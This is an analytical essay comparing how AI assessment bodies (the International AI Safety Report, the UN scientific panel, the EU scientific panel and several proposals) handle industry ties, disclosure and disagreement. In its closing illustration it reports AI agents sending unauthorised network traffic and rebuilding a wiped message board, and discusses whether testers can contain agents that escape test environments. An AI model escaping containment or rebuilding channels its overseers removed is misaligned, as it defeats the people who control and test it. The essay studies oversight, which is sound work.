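The International AI Safety Report began at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to review the evidence on advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. It covers what the most capable models can do, the risks they pose and how to manage those risks, but makes no policy recommendations.

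As chair, Bengio has more power than any member of an Academies committee. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording, so no writer can weaken a sentence by refusing to sign it. He must report disagreements among the writers, because the procedures require the report to acknowledge where and why experts differ. But he decides how to describe them, so the report's balance depends heavily on him.

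The 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides Bengio. Most work at universities or non-profits, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. One works for Apollo Research, the evaluator that agreed access terms with OpenAI nine months later. Another 24 people served as senior advisers, whom the chair also appoints. They include Geoffrey Hinton and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who publicly disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is likely to be.

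According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser, so it is not a consensus finding in the sense used here. Bengio is responsible for every sentence, but readers can't tell how many of the 33 agree with a given one.

Governments contribute through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. If its members can't agree with Bengio, he decides, and they can have their own view printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government can thus record its objection to a paragraph but, unlike with an IPCC summary, can't delete the paragraph.

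Each government decides whom to nominate. Most of the nominees listed in July 2025 in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* were officials or academics, but Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony. The United States nominated a Commerce Department lawyer, but it is not among the 29 countries named in the 2026 edition, even though most of the leading developers are American. Its absence may make the report easier for officials in Washington to ignore, though it doesn't weaken the report's evidence.

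Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a permanent international home, according to the UK government (2025). Nine of the 14 secretariat staff listed in 2026 work at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The procedures contain no rules on funding. Staffing the secretariat also gives the AI Security Institute a small conflict of interest, because the institute tests models and the report assesses how well safety testing works.

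### One sentence on interests

The procedures address conflicts of interest only in part of one sentence, which says reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They set no threshold for shares, have no rule on recusal and bar no one. The list of contributors gives their employers but not their shares, grants or consulting fees. The Academies would exclude the professor with $40,000 of a developer's shares from a study of developers' tests. Under these procedures, the same professor could write the chapter on testing, and readers of the list wouldn't know about the shares.

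The UK government wrote the procedures for the first report and said they should be reviewed and updated before later reports. Its web page records a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no new procedures. A fuller rule on interests would have been an obvious addition to an updated version.

Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, commented on the 2026 edition as reviewers. So did about 30 organisations listed under civil society, though one of these, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. A third list gives the names of informal reviewers but not their employers, so it doesn't show that one of them, James Manyika, works at Google.

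Review by developers is useful because they can correct mistakes about their own models. But they also see the draft conclusions, which a sponsor at the Academies does not. Bengio and colleagues write that the team incorporated feedback "where appropriate", so the companies had no veto. Publishing the comments and replies, as the IPCC does, would let readers see whether a developer had asked for a correction or a gentler conclusion.

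### The UN panel's 40 members

The UN General Assembly created the second panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must summarise existing research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, and they may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Military uses of AI are outside their remit.

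More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the United Nations' panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The secretary-general, António Guterres, then recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

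No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution bars UN system employees but not AI company employees. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Several other members founded or run smaller technology companies.

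Four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies, Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. This is surprising given what governments said they wanted. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes that governments argued over whether they should have any channel of influence over the panel but widely agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies.

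At the appointment vote, Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of what it called his role in managing a state-owned bank. The UN page describes his job more narrowly, as managing director for "human-centric AI" at Sberbank. But Sberbank also develops AI models, so his conflict of interest resembles Nickel's.

Guterres told reporters that all members would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. Nickel serves in a personal capacity, so he doesn't speak for Meta. But Meta still employs him, which would normally keep him off an Academies committee assessing Meta's models.

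The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows why this matters. Its summary praises AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, and a passage on open models mentions Meta's Llama and Sberbank's GigaChat. Any survey of the field might include these examples, and nothing suggests that Barral, Nickel or Neznamov added them. But the panel's account of its process doesn't show who drafted which part. IARC's rule would help by having someone unconnected with a company's product write the passage about it.

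### What members disclose, and to whom

The disclosure rules became stricter as governments negotiated. The United Nations' June 2025 draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged disclosure. The final resolution requires every candidate to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and requires members to keep their disclosures up to date.

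The duty to declare conflicts is broad, but the resolution sets no consequences for having one and doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations. Voluntary contributions to the panel, however, must be public. So an outsider can learn that Japan supports the panel but not whether a member owns shares in a developer.

In the preliminary report, the panel bases its claim to independence mainly on the UN's conduct rules for such experts and on each member's promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise is a partial safeguard, because a member can keep it and still own shares whose value depends on how regulators respond to the report.

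The panel has little secure funding. Under the resolution, Guterres was to support it from existing resources. When a journalist pointed out in February that the UN was running out of money, he replied that he was sure funding could be found. The donors named in July were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the eBay founder's philanthropy. The resolution also encourages private-sector contributions, so a developer could lawfully help fund the panel that assesses its models.

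### A report without rules of procedure

The General Assembly didn't give the panel any rules for drafting or for settling disagreements. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments decide its procedures, including its policy on conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, Britain urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

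The panel first met on March 3. According to Mila, it held more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and released its preliminary report on July 1. Three UN University staff helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration. The United Nations says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which gives members more freedom than IPCC authors have over their summary.

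The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous". The report's account of how they worked gives no threshold for consensus, so either 39 or 25 members might have supported a given sentence.

The panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups that the same resolution set up. On paper, the UN has therefore separated writing the findings from discussing them. But the Dialogue is due to go beyond discussion in 2027, when its co-chairs are to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

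Governments also keep some influence over the panel. In the United Nations report, the panel commits to taking the Dialogue's outcomes into account, and its members say they are ready to take on new tasks from member states. In the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, governments may decide whether the panel continues. They can't edit the report, but members who want the panel to continue have a reason to avoid displeasing them.

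### The critics and their remedies

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers had too little information to judge whether the panel was independent. The five researchers, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, say they have no evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so they are unlikely to oppose the idea.

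Their first complaint is about funding and members' interests. The report names the donors but not the amounts, the conditions, or which support was in kind. It includes no itemised declarations of members' interests like those the European Medicines Agency publishes.

They also argue that the panel played down disagreement. Its job is to document both consensus and dispute, and 40 experts from different fields and regions must disagree about many things. The panel lists seven subjects on which it can't draw confident conclusions, such as whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy. This list is useful for seeing where evidence is missing, but it doesn't show where members interpret the same evidence differently.

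The third complaint is that the panel warns about developers assessing their own models but relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of the critics' examples is an estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing, but that research comes from METR, which developers don't pay. Anthropic's technical report on its own Mythos model, which the panel also cites, is a better example. Banning citations of such reports would be unwise, because they are sometimes the only evidence available. The panel could instead mark each claim that rests on a developer's own tests.

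Tucker and colleagues also want to know how the panel chose its topics. They think it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis mirrors the research of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but without a published method, readers can't tell whether the panel weighed the topics or followed its members' interests.

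Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build and train it. He compares this definition with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU and sees a drift away from human responsibility. The definition could suit developers, but it could equally be the work of computer scientists who wanted a short sentence. A published drafting record might show why the panel chose it.

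Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. The panel should publish its method, including how it chooses priorities, what counts as consensus and how it handles minority views.
2. It should publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert comments.
3. Where members disagree, it should print the competing views with the reasons for each, and state how strong the evidence is.
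4. Members' interests and donors' amounts and conditions should be public, and a standing committee should apply recusal rules and keep teams of authors balanced.
5. Donations should go into a pooled or protected fund, and a firewall should separate the scientific work from the secretariat, which the UN technology office coordinates.

The first and third would take almost no effort, and the panel could adopt both before its next report. The public half of the fourth should also be easy because members have already had to declare their interests. Recusal would take more work. Four members come from large US technology companies, so the panel would need to decide whether they may draft text on frontier models, comment on it or only answer questions.

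The second remedy goes too far if it means publishing who said what. A member who expects her remarks to be published may hesitate to criticise a product made by a colleague's employer. Publishing meeting summaries and review comments would give outsiders most of what they need.

The fifth addresses a real worry, but a pooled fund would still depend on voluntary donations. The firewall might matter more. Governments didn't want to give the secretariat to the UN technology office alone, according to Oweke, yet the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat. His office also does its own policy work and helped review the candidates for the panel.

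Ahmed reported that in September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest over the panel's ties to developers' funders. This acknowledgment is a start, but it doesn't determine what a member with a conflict may do.

### Two reports from overlapping networks

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Another member, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel in 2025, and Gill was the UN's nominee. Mila supplies part of one body's secretariat, and several people from its community contributed to the other body's report.

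The overlap has advantages. The UN panel had about four months to produce its first report, and its chair had already led two editions of a similar report. The two bodies can also divide the subject. The 2026 safety report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's broader work.

But the United Nations report cites the safety report as evidence, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. It cites the safety report, for example, when it claims that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because good evidence may come too late if they wait for it. The safety report uses the same phrase. If the safety report were wrong about something, the United Nations report could easily repeat the mistake.

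Bengio also has more influence over the safety report, where he has the final word, than at the UN, where he is one of two co-chairs among 40 members. His double role is not a financial conflict, but he may find it harder to revise a conclusion he has already signed. The UN panel could ask members who did not work on the safety report to check the claims that rest on it, as IARC does with a member's own study.

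Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. Reports that stress the dangers of AI could help such organisations raise money. That is a good reason to publish his declaration along with everyone else's, but a weak reason to exclude him, since he was worried about AI before LawZero existed.

### The EU's scientific panel and its advisory forum

The EU's scientific panel is part of the system for enforcing the EU's AI Act. Article 68 provides for a panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission selects the experts, and in June 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places.

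Every expert must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. "Provider" covers both OpenAI and a start-up that sells software for reading X-rays. Barral, Nickel and the other UN panel members employed by AI developers would fail this test, and members who run small AI companies might too. The article doesn't specify whether a research grant or a few shares would also end an expert's independence, so that depends on how the Commission applies it.

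The Act also requires each expert to make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. This is close to what Tucker and colleagues want at the UN. If the Commission misjudged a professor with a consulting contract, a journalist could find the contract in her declaration and ask why she was appointed.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties under the Act. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern, and give a point of contact at the developer.

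Suppose the experts learn that agents built on one model keep breaking out of their test environments. They could describe the incidents in an alert. After informing the board of EU member states, the AI Office could demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation raised serious concerns, the Commission could require safeguards or restrict the model's sale in the EU. It could also do nothing, because an alert doesn't oblige it to act.

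The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer when the experts need it for their work. Neither of the other two panels has a comparable power. But the panel depends on the Commission, which chooses the experts and decides whether to pass on their requests and what to do about their alerts. If the Commission held back to avoid a quarrel with the US government over an American model, the experts couldn't investigate the developer on their own.

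Industry has a place on the Act's advisory forum instead. Under Article 67, the Commission appoints the forum's members from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards bodies have permanent seats.

The forum may adopt opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the board asks for them, so despite its name it is not a forum in the sense used here. It is closer to an American committee of representatives, whose members openly speak for an interest. A developer's employee can tell the Commission through the forum that a rule is unworkable, but she has no part in deciding whether the scientific panel sends an alert about her employer's model.

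This division seems better than the UN's for findings about particular companies. It works only if officials give the two kinds of advice different weight, since they may receive a recommendation from the advisory forum and an opinion from the scientific panel in the same week.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | The chair appoints writers and senior advisers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The European Commission |
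| Who pays? | Britain provides the secretariat, with staff from Mila | UN resources and voluntary donors | The EU; member states may pay for help they request |
| Which industry ties are allowed? | No stated limit; companies review the draft | Employment at a developer; members must disclose conflicts | None that compromise independence from AI providers; declarations are public |
| Who drafts? | 33 writers under the chair | Members, with UN staff in support | The experts |
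| How is disagreement settled? | The chair decides; government nominees may add a dissent | No published rule | Left by the Act to more detailed rules |
| Who approves the text? | The chair | The panel, by "broad consensus" | The panel, for an alert |
| What follows from a finding? | No formal step | Presentation at the Global Dialogue | The AI Office may investigate a model |

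## Proposed ways to combine a forum with a findings panel

The EU keeps developers' employees off its scientific panel and gives industry seats on a separate body. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a similar division for the UN while governments were still negotiating its panel. The paper came from the AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford.

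### The Oxford design for the UN

Under the Oxford design, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write an annual report. Former employees of companies and governments could join, but current employees couldn't, and neither could consultants who earn significant fees from them. The explanation of this rule doesn't mention shares, so it is unclear whether someone who left OpenAI last year and kept her shares would qualify.

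Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would collect the evidence. The rule is looser for these groups, and up to three members of each could have ties to industry or civil society. Companies would also get an advisory council, which would comment on drafts of the annual report and could add a footnote if all its members agreed. Morse and colleagues want companies involved because their staff know a lot about what AI can do and may share more of it if the meetings are regular. Requiring unanimity for footnotes is sensible, since it would prevent Meta, for example, from adding a complaint that its competitors thought unfounded.

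A council of 40 states would approve the experts and the final report. Any state could add a footnote saying it disagreed, and a two-thirds majority could change the text. The proposal is based on the view that a report will have more effect on policy if governments have supported it. It uses a two-thirds vote instead of the IPCC's consensus rule because a yearly report can't wait for every government to agree.

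The power to amend is the weakest part of the design. Twenty-seven states could rewrite a finding over the objections of the scientists who wrote it. Governments edit the IPCC's summary too, but according to Bommasani the scientists can veto changes that don't reflect the scientific consensus. Fourteen states could also refuse to approve the Oxford panel's report. The working groups would already have published their own drafts, so governments couldn't hide the evidence, but most ministers would probably read only the final report. Keeping the footnotes and dropping the amendments would let governments object without controlling the text.

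The experts with industry ties are a smaller problem, because the expert committee writes the final report. But the working groups decide by consensus, so one such expert could hold out for milder wording. Giving these experts a non-voting role, as IARC does, would prevent that.

In the end, the General Assembly improved on the Oxford design by giving governments no power to amend the UN panel's reports, but it made no improvement when it let developers' employees join as full members.

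### Two linked reports

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) doubted that any single body could do the whole job. Their paper came out of a workshop that the Oxford initiative held with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A body that includes every country gains political support but works slowly. One that relies on peer-reviewed research is rigorous but can't use the newest information, which companies keep to themselves.

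They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI, continuing the work Britain had started. The two bodies could hold joint events, send observers to each other's meetings, and share advisers or staff.

Sharing experts between the two bodies is the doubtful part. The paper warns that too much entanglement could slow or compromise the independent report, but both bodies need the same scarce experts, so they will tend to share them whatever the plan. Yoshua Bengio already chairs one of today's two panels and co-chairs the other.

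The annual report also needed a permanent host. Of the three candidates, the network of government AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD excludes many countries, and the International Science Council has weaker funding. Two years later, Britain still provides the secretariat.

Pouget and colleagues had advised against a UN report led by scientists, fearing that it would dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from governments taking part. Governments then set up a UN panel that is led by scientists and reports every year. They discuss each report afterwards in the Global Dialogue, which is too late to improve that year's findings. The Dialogue's first session brought all 193 member states to Geneva and drew on the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

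### A conference that forms consensus

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to try three things. A standing working group would work year-round to find agreement on AI policy. A special track would publish papers that survey researchers' views or try to explain conflicting evidence. The conference would also hold a debate on a disputed question and survey researchers before and after the event.

His main reason is the conference's size. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so a NeurIPS survey could describe the field's opinion far better than a panel of 40 can. He suggests starting with technical questions that are delaying policy. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to use tests "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed on which tests qualify.

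Industry's influence on NeurIPS is the obvious difficulty. Bommasani acknowledges that companies have a large presence among attendees, that the conference's leaders have industry ties, and that it depends heavily on industry funding. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. But those rules mostly keep reviewers from judging their colleagues' work. If NeurIPS asked which tests regulators should require, every employee of an AI developer would have a stake in the answer, and these employees would be a large share of the respondents.

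An easy remedy would be to publish company employees' answers separately. If those answers matched everyone else's, industry's presence would matter much less. The working group would need stricter rules because it would present its own conclusions, which makes it a findings committee.

### A confidential panel for safety claims

Four Oxford computer scientists propose a narrower role for NeurIPS. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) addresses papers that claim a frontier model is safe enough to release or falls below some threshold of danger. Developers often withhold the evidence for such claims, sometimes for good reason. For example, a set of questions that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon could itself help someone make one.

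Under the researchers' proposal, a paper would list each safety claim and include the evidence for it if publishing that evidence was safe. If it wasn't, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence in confidence and publish a short statement on whether it supports the claim. If even the panel couldn't see the evidence, the paper could still mention the claim, but couldn't use it to argue that the model was safe to release. The researchers call this "right-scaling", and any findings committee could copy it.

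Academics on the panel must not have received funding from a frontier developer in the previous 24 months. Members also withdraw from a case if they have written a paper with its authors in the past five years, have close family at the company, or own its shares other than through an ordinary index fund. These rules are stricter than the National Academies' policy, which exempts unrestricted grants and shareholdings below $15,000. Company researchers may advise the panel but not vote, and the public statement records what they contributed.

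The rule for evaluators is weaker. Their staff can join if no single developer provides most of the organisation's funding, so an employee of an evaluator that got 45 percent of its income from OpenAI could be a member. That member would have to withdraw from judging OpenAI's papers, but could still judge a competitor's.

Anonymous review also makes recusal harder. Like NeurIPS reviewers, members of the confidential panel wouldn't see authors' names, so they couldn't tell when to withdraw from a developer's case. The institution hosting the secure review would know the names, so it would have to check each paper against the members' declarations. Members might still guess the developer, since few companies train frontier models.

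The proposal estimates that each paper would take the whole panel 40 to 60 hours in total, or about eight hours per member. That seems short, given that the panel in its invented example receives 2,400 test questions with their scores, the scoring rules and raw logs from the model.

The larger limitation is that developers would decide what to submit. The first version of the panel would handle at most five papers per cycle, and a developer could avoid it by publishing a claim on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. This is probably true of their research papers, but a company that has decided to release a model next week won't wait for a conference.

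### Research that needs no access to models

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a permanent research body with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year, located away from any political capital. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, avoids the problem of access by choosing questions that don't require it.

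His model is RAND, the American research organisation whose scholars helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. He points out that they didn't need enriched uranium to do this. Similarly, a scholar can study how AI companies compete, or whether they would follow a rule that cost them money, without seeing an unreleased model. A body that asks developers for nothing also has no reason to please them.

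The funding plan responds to failures elsewhere. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 despite the institute's outside funding, and the US AI Safety Institute lost its original mission within about eighteen months. Wallsten wants an irrevocable endowment so that a donor who disliked a report couldn't stop paying. If the body spent 4 or 5 percent of the endowment each year, it would need $240 million to $300 million. That is a lot for 14 scholars, but comparable to the $280 million irrevocable trust of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts.

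The proposal is less useful as a forum. The closest precedent Wallsten cites is the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre where companies pay for access to ideas but can't direct the research.

Wallsten accepts that officials would have to ask someone else what a new model can do. He also wants the body to judge whether developers' safety frameworks constrain their behaviour, and to analyse incidents after they happen. He says neither task requires a model's weights or training data. But both may require internal records, which is a more awkward problem. For example, an outsider who reads a developer's promise to pause after a warning can't see whether managers received one and carried on.

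Wallsten gives reasons he might be wrong, including that AI governance may not be a well-defined enough problem for such a body to solve. He would redesign or abandon the body if its research hadn't informed any decisions within five years. This is a useful safeguard, but whether a government uses research doesn't reliably show whether the research is good.

### Two other plans from 2026

For a project on how scientists use AI, the National Academies plan to have a standing committee hold public sessions and a small group of experts write papers that draw partly on those discussions. Holding public discussions before writing papers would also suit a panel on frontier AI safety. However, the Academies' papers are supposed to highlight best practices, so readers may mistake them for formal recommendations.

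*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on who can stop a developer than on who advises it. It proposes that developers record who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand, and what happened to the challenge. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The challengers' names would stay with the supervisor so that a junior engineer could object without facing retaliation.

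For now they ask only that developers start publishing, since a company can do that alone. Contracts, an independent body and laws would come later. Until then, each developer would write its own record, and no outsider would have the power to check it.

### An illustration: can testers contain these models?

The details of the following example are invented, except where they come from a named source. Suppose a government department wants to know whether developers can contain their most capable agents during testing. Containing an agent means keeping it from reaching any computer that the testers haven't opened to it.

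Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped its agents' message board, the agents built another within days. The UN panel's September brief on the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief dealt mainly with this one incident, but the department wants an answer for a whole class of models.

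An academy of sciences first holds a two-day public forum. Developers' staff attend, along with government testers, computer security researchers and engineers from Hugging Face. A developer's engineer says that a realistic test needs some access to the internet. A professor replies that a copy of the relevant websites would be enough. Nobody settles the argument or votes, but the academy learns that the answer may depend on the kind of test. It publishes the forum's proceedings.

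A competition lawyer should also attend the forum. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that a lawsuit already alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Participants may therefore describe how they isolate a model, but may not discuss release dates or how fast to develop the next model.

The academy's staff then publish a draft charge for comment and agree the final version with the department. Developers can comment like anyone else but have no role in approving the charge. The final version reads: "For models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, how reliably do the isolation methods in use on 1 March 2027 prevent access to outside systems during testing, and under what conditions do they fail?" The charge defines the models by what they can do, so the answer can also apply to future models.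 It leaves out whether developers should stop testing, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

The academy appoints a panel of nine. No member has worked for a developer or taken money from one in the past 24 months, and none owns shares in one outside an index fund. Free access to models counts as funding if it comes with limits on publication. The academy publishes all nine members' declarations of interests.

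Three of the panel's nine members study the developers' confidential test logs in secure rooms and write a technical report, and the other six question them about it. Engineers from two developers serve as non-voting specialists. They describe their own companies' methods and answer questions, then leave before the panel discusses its conclusions. The nine members draft the findings themselves. Each finding needs seven votes, and members who disagree can publish their reasons.

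Five outside experts review the draft, and one of them also sees the confidential report. Each developer checks only the passages that contain its own secrets. The academy publishes the report nine months after the forum. One finding might be that software barriers alone don't reliably contain these models (high confidence). Another might be that a physically separate network does reliably contain them, as long as nobody carries data across (medium confidence).

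| | May speak | Sees confidential data | Drafts findings | Votes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | At the forum, and to the panel as witnesses or specialists | Their own company's | No | No | For their own time and the secure rooms |
| Three panel members | In all panel meetings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Six panel members | In all panel meetings | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside reviewers | In writing, on the draft | One of the five | No | No | No |
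| The department | At the forum and on the charge | No | No | No | The academy's full cost, in advance |
| The public | At the forum and in comment periods | No | No | No | Only through taxes |

If no department would pay, a pooled fund could do so, provided its donors had no say over the charge or the members.

### Four ways the example could fail

The academy may not find nine suitable people because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes, many frontier AI experts own equity in the companies. The academy's best answer is to recruit for knowledge of containment instead of experience with frontier models. People who study malicious software or have run a high-security biology laboratory have that knowledge.

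These members will need a month or two to learn how AI agents behave, and they may miss something that an insider would notice at once. The two specialists can help, but they will tend to see the problem as their employers do. The academy should also adopt the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors, so that a member can't take a job with a developer the week after publication. This will deter some younger researchers, for whom such a job may be the obvious next step.

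A developer may also refuse to show its logs. The panel can then follow the rule Vishwarupe and colleagues propose and claim no more than the evidence it has seen supports. It would publish its request and the refusal, and exclude that developer's methods from its reassuring findings.

But Vishwarupe and colleagues designed the rule for developers who want to claim that a model is safe. A developer whose agents have escaped three times may prefer to claim nothing, and would be glad if the report left it out. The panel's charge should therefore require the report to state by default that nobody has shown a developer's containment to work, unless the panel has seen evidence. This is somewhat unfair to a small company that can't afford a secure room, because it gets the same statement as a large one that is hiding an escape. The panel may also have the least to report about the most important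 models.

By the time the report appears, developers will have changed their models and perhaps their test environments. Nguyen and colleagues warn that certifying a system at a single point in time fails when the system changes between measurements. The panel can tie each finding to stated conditions, such as the network's design, and let the whole report expire after a year. Every four months, three members check whether the conditions still hold and publish a page, much shorter than a rapid consultation, on whether each finding stands.

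If each check took as much work as one of the reviews Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, three checks a year would take 120 to 180 hours of members' time. The developers would have to keep their secure rooms open, and the department would have to pay for the checks in advance. Three people checking quickly will also make more mistakes than nine people working for months. When a new model does something nobody expected, the panel may have to withdraw a finding before it has a replacement, which leaves officials without an answer when they most want one.

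The department itself may reject the result. In the example, the academy holds the money and the right to publish, so the department can't block the report. It can add a signed dissent, as states could under the Oxford design, but it can't amend the text.

The government can still ignore the findings. The contract should therefore require a named official to reply within 60 days and give reasons for rejecting any finding. The reply would show whether the official disputes the evidence or accepts it but has decided to tolerate the risk, which a government is entitled to do. Rosenbacke and colleagues want something similar inside developers, where the record would name anyone who overrode a warning.

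Under this rule, a department that has to explain in public why it rejected one report may ask a blander question next time, or not commission a study at all. The academy could pay for the next study itself, as the National Academies did with their climate review, but then no official would have promised to reply.
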